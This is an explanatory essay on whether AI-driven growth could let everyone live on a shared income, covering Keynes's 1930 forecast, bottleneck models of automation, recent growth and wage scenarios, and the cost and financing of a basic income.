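# Economic abundance from AI and the freedom to choose how to live

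## What is the idea, and where does it come from?

Artificial intelligence may come to do most of the work people are now paid for, and do it more cheaply. Some technology executives, economists and campaigners argue that a society with such machines could give everyone enough income to live as they choose, whether or not they have a job. People could study, raise children, make music, start a company or do very little.

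The argument runs through six linked premises:

1. AI raises output per person to many times today's level.
2. Some institution, usually a state, collects a large part of the gains and shares them with everyone.
3. The sharing lasts, even after employers no longer need most workers.
4. The income buys what people need in order to live as they choose.
5. People then choose for themselves, free of coercion and manipulation.
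6. People who choose very different lives can share a society without making each other's choices impossible.

Growth forecasts bear only on the argument's first premise. Whether people share the gains, and for how long, depends on politics, and even people with a reliable monthly income could have few options worth having. The argument's aim is what the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs calls real freedom, which is having the means, as well as the legal right, to do what one might want to do.

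### Output, pay and ownership

GDP per person is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. That value is also somebody's income. The labour share is the fraction of national income that pays for work. Most of the rest is the capital share, which goes to owners of assets such as company shares, buildings and land. *Why Are We Still Working This Hard?* (Stella, 2026) traced American household spending back through every supplier in the national accounts. Of the money that reached Americans in 2023, 66 percent paid for work and 34 percent went to owners. The richest tenth of households received two-thirds of the income from ownership.

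An invented country of 100 people has a GDP of $9 million a year, or $90,000 per person. Two-thirds of that is income from work (the labour share), so people receive an average of $60,000 from work and $30,000 from ownership. The country's firms then acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all the cognitive work people do, at least as well. Output rises fivefold, to $450,000 per person, but firms need few employees and the labour share drops to one-tenth. Average income from work falls by a quarter, to $45,000, while average income from ownership rises to $405,000. Someone with neither a job nor any shares gets none of this income.

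A basic income is a regular cash payment to every person, with no means test and no duty to work. If this country's government took a fifth of the owners' income and divided it equally, everyone would receive $81,000 a year, nearly as much as the economy used to produce per person. The owners would still keep more than ten times what they had at the start. This calculation doesn't account for how owners might respond to the tax, for instance by investing less or moving abroad. But it explains why advocates think sharing could be generous and still leave owners far richer, and why growth alone would free nobody from work.

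Abundance here means output per person many times today's level, with some things still scarce. Machines might make food and medical advice almost free, but there would still be only so many houses on a given seafront. Public statements often blur the difference between this kind of abundance and an end to scarcity. In July 2026 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told *The Economist* that money will be irrelevant by 2036 because AI and robots will supply more than anyone could consume (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). But as long as anything stays scarce, including seafront houses, people need some way to settle who gets it, and they usually use prices. Musk also forecasts a high income for everyone, which makes little sense if money is irrelevant.

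### Keynes's forecast and how it turned out

The best-known ancestor of the idea is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote during the Depression. He reasoned mostly from compound growth. If capital grew by 2 percent a year, the world would have about seven and a half times as much equipment after 100 years, and technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 percent a year. Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high by 2030. He thought the struggle for subsistence could then be over, or nearly so, if there were no important wars and no important rise in population.

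Keynes expected some wants and some work to remain. People feel some needs whatever their neighbours have, and a rich society can satisfy these. Other needs are for superiority over the neighbours, and Keynes thought these might be insatiable, because the standard rises with everyone's income. He also thought most people would be unhappy without any work, so they would share what was left as widely as possible, in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week". The essay describes "technological unemployment", in which machines replace workers faster than new uses for labour appear, as a temporary problem of adjustment.

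Keynes's income forecast came true early, at least in the United States. By Stella's figures, output per person in 2024 was 7.8 times its 1930 level, despite a world war and a near-tripling of the population. Keynes had assumed that such things would not happen.

The fifteen-hour week never came. Working hours fell for decades, then stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*. In American business, hours worked per head of population were 10 percent higher in 2024 than in 1973, partly because more women had taken paid jobs. Technology would have allowed a week nearly that short. An hour of work now yields two and a half times what it did in 1973, so sixteen hours of work today produce as much as forty hours did then.

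One explanation is that people preferred more goods to more time, which would fit what Keynes wrote about the desire for superiority. But Stella's figures suggest that many ordinary workers never had the choice. An hour of ordinary pay, the pay of private employees who are not managers or supervisors, buys only 19 percent more than it did in 1973. Someone content to buy what a forty-hour week bought then would still have to work thirty-four hours. Owners received about a fifth of the gap between output and ordinary pay, and about two-fifths reflects pay rising faster for the highest-paid workers than for the rest. The remainder is a mixture of prices, benefits and mismatched measures that Stella could not cleanly separate. The pay figures also leave out housing costs and cover only one country. Western Europeans took more of their gains as time off.

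Living standards rose almost as much as Keynes hoped, but the freedom he expected to follow mostly did not. This is a reason to be cautious about the AI version of the argument, but it doesn't disprove it, because no country spent those decades trying to pay everyone an income whether or not they worked.

### The AI version

Keynes expected people to keep working, for fewer and fewer hours, and to receive their share of the new wealth through their jobs. That could work while production required people as well as machines, because owners had to compete for workers and pay tended to rise with output. If AI can do practically everything, most people will no longer receive the gains through wages and will need another way to share in them.

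The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public declaration with more than 1,000 signatories, proposes an "AI dividend", a permanent and unconditional income floor that "turns nonhuman labor into human freedom". Signatories include the former US presidential candidate Andrew Yang, the Nobel-winning economist Vernon Smith and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They base their case on fairness as much as on forecasts. They argue that everyone is owed a share because companies trained AI on what everyone has written, drawn and recorded, and built it on publicly funded research. That argument would hold even if AI added little to output, but the dividend would then be small. The signatories value the money chiefly because it would give people the power to refuse, whether that means turning down a bad job or leaving an abusive home. They concede that cash alone will not solve problems in housing,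 education or health care.

Musk makes the grandest promises. On 29 September 2026, standing beside President Trump at the White House, he called an "age of abundance" by far the most likely outcome, one in which "we don't have just universal basic income, we have universal HIGH income". He said robots and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would also give everyone better medical care than he gets now. When a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied that jobs have always changed. Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'* that Musk used the phrase "universal high income" at a British summit on AI safety in 2023 without explaining how it differs from universal basic income.

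The reporter had in effect asked who would pay, and the reply did not answer that. In *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, Stanciuc (2026) compared the exchange with current figures. Americans spend almost twice as much per person on health care as people in comparable rich countries, yet 26.7 million of them went the whole previous year without health insurance, so high spending has not brought access for all. Musk also has products to sell. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot, and xAI, which Musk founded, trains AI models. People who expect robots and AI to bring them a high income have less reason to want limits on either.

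Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who co-founded Sun Microsystems, shares the forecast and adds a condition. In a March 2026 interview with Fortune, he said that from about 2030 AI will be able to do 80 percent of all jobs. His forecast, like Musk's, includes robots, so it goes beyond AGI. He expects that the $15 trillion of American GDP that pays for labour "will mostly go away", and that by 2040 an income of $30,000, or even $10,000, may buy much more than $100,000 does today. Total spending can fall while inflation-adjusted GDP rises, if people get more goods at much lower prices. People who lose their wages would still need another source of income to buy those goods.

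Khosla's essay *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?* (2024) projects that GDP per person would reach about $1 million if growth ran at 5 percent a year for fifty years. Output would grow more than elevenfold in that time, compared with almost threefold at 2 percent. Khosla writes that the good outcome is "only possible with a UBI-like mechanism" (UBI is universal basic income), and that governments could build up "transition funds" like those Norway built from oil. In Khosla's words, "Capitalism operates by the permission of democracy." When Musk predicted in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla added that this would happen "only if the politics permits this great abundance".

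Fortune reported in 2024 that Khosla is an investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In the essay, he predicts that labour will lose value relative to capital, which would shift a large amount of income to investors, and he asks voters to redistribute some of it. He deserves some credit for proposing this against his interest as an investor. Other parts of the essay suit an investor better, such as his claim that losing the AI race to China is a larger and more immediate danger than losing control of AI.

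OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed position more than once. He helped to fund a $14 million study of cash payments, according to JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income*, and in 2021 published a calculation of what taxes on companies and land could pay each adult. He later suggested "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of the computing power behind a future OpenAI model to use, resell or give away, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*. In April 2026 he told *The Atlantic*, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did," and supported "collective ownership" instead. The difference between a fixed payment and an ownership stake matters if AI keeps improving. In the invented country above, if output doubled again, a fixed payment of $81,000 would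 stay the same, while a one-fifth stake in the owners' income would double.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in firms that adopt AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. It calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Bargaining over the size of a public stake began soon afterwards. Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026) reports that Senator Sanders wanted the public to own 50 percent of the big AI companies. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked for a meeting and told Sanders that public equity was right but 50 percent was too much. By July, OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent stake for the US government, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered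 Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). Divided equally among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of roughly $125 each.

OpenAI could gain a lot in return. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a government that owned part of the company would have a financial interest in whether to restrict its models. News of the offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of GPT-5.6, but The Next Web also reported that the two sides had been discussing a deal for more than a year, so the delay may not have prompted the offer. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. Universal basic compute has a more obvious commercial benefit for OpenAI, because it would give every citizen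 access to the company's product.

Dario Amodei, who heads the rival developer Anthropic, is more guarded. In an essay quoted in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026), he writes that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, long-term income support will probably be necessary, and that taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could finance it. Anthropic would presumably be one of the companies paying. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary quoted in the same article, thinks self-interest may also lead AI companies to back income support, since they will need customers with money to spend. But each company would benefit most if the others funded its customers' incomes, so this motive is a better reason to tax all of them than to expect voluntary contributions.

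In October 2026, Anthropic announced a public fund seeded with 5 percent of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, and Elon Musk announced a gift of SpaceX shares to American children. In *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI*, the investor Peter Diamandis (2026) calculated that the two gifts together equal about two days of Americans' earnings from work.

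## How much could AI raise output, and what would happen to wages?

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from an extra tenth of a percentage point a year, or less, to total growth of 30 percent a year. Anyone who hopes to live on a share of the gains needs to know which forecast is closer to the truth and how much of the gains would reach people through their wages. Economists on both sides mostly use the same basic model of automation, so readers can see where they disagree.

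### How bottlenecks limit growth

In the task model, an economy produces output by combining many tasks, such as reviewing contracts, laying bricks and washing patients. People or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When machines become cheaper at a task, the money that used to pay its workers goes to the machines' owners, and the displaced workers look for work in the remaining tasks.

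Output rises when this happens, but by how much depends on whether plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. A hospital with unlimited free diagnoses still needs people to operate, nurse and clean. Economists call the slow tasks bottlenecks, or weak links. A simple formula captures their effect:

G = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/m]

Here s is the share of all spending that went to the automated tasks beforehand, m is how many times as much of that work gets done after automation, and G is how many times as large total output becomes. Suppose a third of spending goes on office work. If AI gets ten times as much of it done, total output rises by 43 percent. If AI gets a hundred times as much done, output rises by 49 percent, and no further increase in office work can raise the gain above 50 percent. Improvements beyond the first tenfold increase add little because the other two-thirds of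 the economy has not changed.

The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. This elasticity measures how readily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, more of one task can't make up for less of another at all. At one or above, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage elsewhere, and the bottleneck disappears. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, prefer 0.3, because most studies find that machines and workers are poor substitutes for each other, and tasks should be even poorer substitutes. If machines do an infinite amount of the automated work, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. The table applies that expression to larger and larger parts of the economy.

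| Share of spending on the automated tasks | Output multiple at an elasticity of 0.3 | Output multiple at an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly, software) | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| 33% (roughly, cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 67% (roughly, all paid work) | 1.6 | 3 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 |

The second row comes closest to AGI without robots. Even infinitely productive cognitive work would raise output by only a fifth to a half, far short of abundance. For output to rise fivefold, as it did in the invented country, machines would have to take over tasks worth 80 percent of spending if the elasticity is 0.5, or about 98 percent if it is 0.3.

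This arithmetic is too pessimistic in assuming that the displaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.3 would be nearly a half instead of a fifth. The calculation also leaves out new investment and faster research, which add up over decades.

The history of computers fits the bottleneck view. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3 percent in the dot-com years to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti. Computing became so cheap that a smaller share of income goes to it, and a larger share goes to tasks that improved more slowly. If computing could easily replace everything else, its share should have risen.

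Past growth came mainly from extending machines to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American business would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. That figure is shaky because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. If automation went at half the pace the tool estimated, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would drop from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

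They also project two futures in which automation and research speed each other up. In the slow one, machines keep improving at their historical pace. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent above the old trend. In the fast one, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. The equations give infinite income before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The fast path starts from growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the normal American rate, so it is better read as an outer limit than as a description of today's economy.

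If 3 percent of tasks could never be automated, growth would eventually fall to about half a percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. On the slow path, though, the difference would not be noticeable for about 75 years. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) concludes that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links.

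### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote the most detailed recent scenarios, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, using a task model of the American economy that they built for the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic, like any AI company, has an interest in large forecasts, but the economists attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they published a tool that lets anyone change the assumptions.

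The model divides workers into two groups. AI can affect the tasks of the 62 percent who work in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. It cannot affect the tasks of everyone else, such as builders and electricians, because the model includes no advances in robotics. Each scenario specifies how much work AI can do, how often people use it for that work, how much it raises productivity when they do, how often it replaces a worker instead of assisting one, and how many new tasks appear for people. Displaced workers have to search for new jobs, mostly outside the cognitive group, and the longer this takes, the higher unemployment rises.

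All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026. The figures below are for the start of 2030, and "without AI" refers to an economy growing 2 percent a year.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
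| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
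| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario amounts to ten extra months of ordinary growth. In the substantial one, the economy grows faster than the 4.7 percent it reached at the height of the dot-com boom. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expect from AI and ran the answers through the model. The median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI, although about 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time on tasks that suit it.

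Even the extreme scenario does not bring abundance by 2030, since output is then only a third higher than it would otherwise have been. Abundance would come later if growth continued at 15 percent a year, which would increase output per person tenfold in about fifteen years. Growth could also be faster than in this scenario. AI barely speeds up research in the model, partly because Korinek and colleagues left out some of the ways research and automation could accelerate each other, and they describe their estimate of this effect as probably a lower bound.

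In the extreme scenario, workers as a group gain almost nothing from this growth, because their share of output falls by a quarter while output rises by nearly a third. Suppose the economy would have produced $100 without AI, with $60 going to workers and $40 to owners. With AI it produces $132. Workers receive 45 percent of that, which is still about $60, and owners receive nearly $73.

Total pay stays roughly flat, but it shifts from cognitive workers to builders, carers and drivers. When AI takes over a task, the AI's owners receive everything that employers used to pay people for doing it, however small the saving. Cognitive workers end up with lower wages and a fifth fewer jobs, and their combined pay falls by 31 percent. But the economy now produces far more cognitive work, and it needs builders, carers and drivers to make use of it. The supply of these workers now limits output, so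 their wages rise by a third. Their combined pay rises by nearly as much as cognitive workers lose.

The gains and losses cancel so neatly partly because of an assumption about how readily investors supply more machines and data centres when returns rise. Nobody has measured this well for AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that investors supply 3 percent more capital when the return on it rises by 1 percent. If investors supply only 1 percent more, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9 percent lower than without AI, and Korinek and colleagues' figures imply that total labour income falls by about a sixth. If capital is unlimited at the old rate of return, the average wage is 30 percent higher than without AI, and labour income rises by about a sixth. Workers benefit from cheap, plentiful machines as long as the economy still needs people to work alongside them.

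To make up for what cognitive workers lose in the extreme scenario, the government would have to pay them about 9 percent of GDP, Korinek and colleagues calculate. That is about as much as Social Security and Medicare cost together. The rest of the economy would still be more than 20 percent better off. But if AI displaced many workers while making work only moderately more productive, and capital was slow to arrive, compensating cognitive workers would use up 84 percent of the gain in GDP.

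### When machines can do all the essential work

The scenarios stop in 2030, while people are still doing most tasks. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) had already outlined what might follow. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and population growth kept wages near subsistence. Afterwards, labour became the scarce input because firms could build more machines but not more workers. Output in the rich countries rose about twentyfold, and wages rose with it. If AI and robots can do everything people can, labour will no longer be scarce. Korinek writes production as Y = A F(K, L + M), where Y is output, A is technology, K is ordinary capital, L is people and M is machines that can replace them. Because L and M are added together, firms can make up for a shortage of workers by building more machines.

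Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what wages would be if AI could eventually do all valuable work, including physical work through robots, and the supply of computing power kept growing without limit. (Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while live performance and hospitality are probably supplementary. In his model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

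People would still earn wages, because employing them saves computing power, which is valuable. Suppose the computing needed to do an accountant's work costs $40,000 a year. An employer would then pay an accountant up to $40,000. The same limit applies to work that machines never take over, because that work stays human only while people do it for no more than it would cost to replace them. If singers' pay rose above that cost, somebody would replace them.

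When all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's result simplifies to Y = A(Q + H), where Y is output, Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. The labour share is H/(Q + H). If Q and H are both 100, workers receive half of all income. If Q then grows to 900, output rises fivefold and the labour share falls to a tenth, but workers receive the same amount as before. As Q keeps growing, the labour share approaches zero.

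The theorem gives no date. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain does, replacing eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times the world's current computing power. Computing power would have to grow by that much before the labour share fell to a half. AI might do many jobs with much less computing than a brain uses, in which case the share would fall sooner.

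Pay need not fall even if workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. Restrepo argues that total wages could not end up below their level before AGI. If a group of workers moved to a zone without AGI, they could produce as much as they did before AGI. But a competitive economy already arranges work as productively as possible, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must therefore already contribute, and earn, at least that much outside the zone.

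The argument concerns total wages, so workers in particular occupations could still lose heavily. It assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources, but workers in the zone would also need land and energy, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo replies that AGI would help to expand those supplies, and that the combined total of wages and returns to land would still rise. Tenants don't receive the returns to land, however, so they could still end up worse off.

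The roughness of the transition depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms first automate the tasks that need the least of it, workers move gradually to other tasks, and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and progress in algorithms is the limit, each breakthrough can put people out of work immediately. Workers whose skills remain scarce may earn a large premium for a while, but they lose it suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

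Restrepo also considers an economy in which AI does the scientific research, improving technology and making both computing and workers more productive. His equations imply that wages would then rise, though more slowly than output. For example, if computing power grew by 10 percent a year, and the increasing difficulty of making discoveries held technological progress to 5 percent, output would grow by 15 percent a year and wages by 5 percent. Wages would be growing much faster than they do today, but the labour share would still fall towards zero.

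People could keep their jobs, and even earn more, while nearly all of the new wealth goes to the owners of machines. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, builders and carers do well because the economy still needs their work, whereas in Restrepo's long run it no longer needs human workers at all.

### The case for small effects

Sceptics get a small estimate by multiplying the share of tasks AI can help with by the fraction of that work for which people really use it, the saving each time, and labour's share of costs. In the modest scenario this comes to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.7 percent more productivity by 2030. Jones and Tonetti report that the economist Daron Acemoglu used this kind of calculation in 2024 and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel changed some of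 his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, which would make for a good decade but would not transform the economy.

Labour market data so far are consistent with the sceptics' view. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist who co-wrote the scenarios, wrote that he and his colleagues "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", Fortune (2026) reported. Unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen faster in jobs where people use Anthropic's Claude to automate many tasks than in other jobs. McCrory's assessment is more convincing because his company's chief executive has warned of mass unemployment.

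AI has probably not yet spread far enough to show up in national productivity figures. According to Census Bureau surveys that Korinek and colleagues use, 18 percent of American firms used AI in late 2025, most of them for only a few tasks. The economists estimate that by mid-2026 AI could help with about 14 percent of the economy's work and that people used it for a tenth of that. With those numbers, the sceptics' formula gives a total productivity gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. A gain that small would be hard to detect, since official figures show that productivity in American business grew by an average of 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023.

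GDP is also a poor guide because building a data centre counts towards it whether or not anyone puts the centre to good use. AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a Business Today figure in EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). A construction boom could lift growth for several years without making the economy more productive, and growth would slow when the building stopped.

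The absence of an effect so far fits both the modest and the extreme scenarios, because the scenarios hardly differ before 2028. The sceptics' better evidence is historical. New technologies have usually taken decades to spread, and computers changed almost every office without producing anything like 15 percent growth. Many economists still find this persuasive. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* describes a scenario that raises economists' forecasts, but even there the median is growth of 3.5 percent a year by 2050, close to the pace of the postwar boom. In that scenario, the share of adults in the labour force falls from about 62 percent to 55 percent, and AI accounts for roughly half of the drop.

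### What separates the forecasts

Moderate disagreements about each input lead to very different estimates of AI's effect on productivity, because the inputs are multiplied together. Between the modest and extreme scenarios for 2030, the share of tasks AI can affect rises from 20 to 50 percent, the share of that work for which people use it rises from 20 to 60 percent, and the saving from each use rises by a factor of 2.7. No input more than triples, but together they make the direct effect on productivity twenty times as large. People who see AI improve every few months tend to choose high values for all three, while those who study how slowly firms reorganise tend to choose low ones.

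Over a longer period, growth depends most on when the last bottlenecks are removed. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey traces the dispute largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously constrain growth. Bayesian Investor takes the other side in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), and found much of a talk by Jones sensible, but expects automation to come sooner. The fastest path in the talk reached growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, while Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then. The timing depends largely on robots. Few weak links will be left if robots arrive soon after AGI, but the economy could still be short of plumbers, even with almost free expertise, if robots take decades.

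Wage forecasts depend on the same question, but faster automation does not always lower pay. As long as some essential work needs people, rapid growth raises the wages of those who can do it. Once no essential work needs people, a wage can't exceed the cost of a machine that does the same job. Someone who expects explosive growth could therefore predict that builders' wages will boom in the 2030s and that labour's share of income will later fall to nearly zero.

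Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities, use and productivity gains are growing, although other economic shocks could hide the early signs. According to EconoTimes, the economist Benjamin Moll has bet the philosopher William MacAskill and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that American GDP per person will not rise by 15 percent in a single year before the end of 2033. Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won, so the bet makes financial sense for MacAskill and Patel only if they think the chance of such a year is more than one in five. In the extreme scenario, they would win by the start of 2030.

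## How large an income could everyone be paid, and how could it be raised?

The size of a basic income depends on how much the economy produces and how much of that the government pays out:

payment per person = share of GDP transferred × GDP per person

American GDP per person is about $90,000 a year, so a tenth of GDP would give everyone, including children, $9,000. The table shows how ten years of growth in GDP per person would change the payment. All amounts are yearly and in today's prices.

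| | GDP per person | Payment at 10% of GDP | Payment at 20% | Payment at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $90,000 | $9,000 | $18,000 | $27,000 |
| Ten years at 2% growth | $109,700 | $11,000 | $21,900 | $32,900 |
| Ten years at 5% | $146,600 | $14,700 | $29,300 | $44,000 |
| Ten years at 10% | $233,400 | $23,300 | $46,700 | $70,000 |
| Ten years at 15% | $364,100 | $36,400 | $72,800 | $109,200 |

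Fast growth can make up for paying out a small share of GDP. After ten years of 15 percent annual growth, a tenth of GDP would pay everyone more than three-tenths would after ten years at 2 percent. The normal American rate is 2 percent, and the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario reaches roughly 15 percent by 2030.

The United States could fund a substantial payment even without AI. A fifth of its current GDP would give everyone $18,000 a year, slightly more than the official poverty line of about $16,000 for someone living alone. A family of four would get $72,000. If the government paid only adults, each payment could be about a quarter larger.

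The difficulty is raising the money. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, put American tax revenue at around 25 percent of GDP. Paying out another 20 percent of GDP would bring taxes to 45 percent, about as much as Denmark collects. Cutting existing benefits could save money, but then pensioners and disabled people would gain less than the table suggests, and some could end up worse off.

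The table also assumes the payment stays at the same share of GDP. A fixed payment would become a smaller share as the economy grew, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests tying a basic income to total output or total capital.

### Gross and net cost

The gross cost of a basic income is the sum of all the payments. The net cost is the amount that moves from some people to others, which is smaller because most people both pay the tax and receive the payment. In the example below, five people have an average income of $90,000, and a 20 percent tax funds a payment of $18,000 to each of them.

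| Income | Tax | Payment | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,000 | $18,000 | +$16,000 |
| $30,000 | $6,000 | $18,000 | +$12,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 | +$6,000 |
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 | −$2,000 |
| $250,000 | $50,000 | $18,000 | −$32,000 |

The gross cost is $90,000, or 20 percent of all income. The net cost is $34,000, or 7.6 percent, which is what the two people who lose money give up between them. Critics therefore exaggerate when they call the whole $90,000 a burden. But the net cost alone, which some advocates cite, doesn't reflect that some people will work or invest less because everyone now keeps 20 cents less of each extra dollar.

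A basic income has a low net cost when most people have incomes of their own. AI could bring the net cost closer to the gross cost by leaving fewer people with such incomes. If the richest person received all $450,000 and the others nothing, the same tax and payments would transfer $72,000 to them, or 16 percent of all income.

### What it would take to compensate workers

Keeping workers as well off as they would have been without AI could cost much less than paying everyone a basic income. The economist Alex Tabarrok sets out the calculation in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), a summary of his paper on the blog he shares with Tyler Cowen. He assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year and workers would receive 60 percent of it. If AI raises growth to g, total labour income after ten years is still as high as it would have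 been without AI so long as the labour share is at least

60% × [1.02 / (1 + g)]¹⁰

If the economy grows 5 percent a year, the labour share can fall to about 45 percent before workers as a group lose anything. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent, because the economy is then more than twice as large as it would have been. At 15 percent, the formula gives 18 percent.

If the labour share falls further, workers would need a transfer to make up their loss. Tabarrok compares three views of the next ten years. A pessimist about AI's economic value, in the spirit of Daron Acemoglu, expects growth of 2.1 percent and a labour share of 56.6 percent, so workers would need a transfer of 2.7 percent of GDP. Tabarrok leans towards growth of 4.1 percent and a labour share of 51.4 percent, which would leave both workers and owners better off without any transfer. A techno-optimist, in the spirit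 of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, expects growth of 10 percent and a labour share of 22.9 percent. Even then, a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP would make up workers' loss.

The arithmetic is right, but the standard is low, because the transfer would leave workers in the techno-optimist's economy only as well off as they would have been without AI. Even after paying for it, owners would have nearly four times as much as they would have had without AI. Divided equally among all Americans, 5.3 percent of GDP would be about $12,400 a year each. That would help people who had lost their jobs, but most of them would still need one.

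The result also depends on fast growth. Tabarrok notes that redistribution becomes very difficult if AI cuts the labour share sharply while growth stays ordinary. With growth of 2.5 percent and a labour share of 40 percent, his formula implies a transfer of 17 percent of GDP, more than three times what the techno-optimist's economy needs. Ordinary growth and a low labour share could occur together, since AI can replace workers without adding much to output. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) treats faster productivity growth, job losses and a rising capital share as separate possibilities that could occur in different combinations.

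Totals also don't show how individual workers fare. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, workers as a group break even, but compensating those in cognitive jobs for their losses would still take about 9 percent of GDP.

In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that this figure overstates the problem. A retiring accountant doesn't need to retrain as a nurse, and young people can train as nurses from the start, so over ten years much of the adjustment could happen without anyone losing a job. He also points out that governments have paid large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and when Britain abolished slavery it paid the slaveowners about 5 percent of GDP. Both payments were temporary, but displaced workers might need support for decades.

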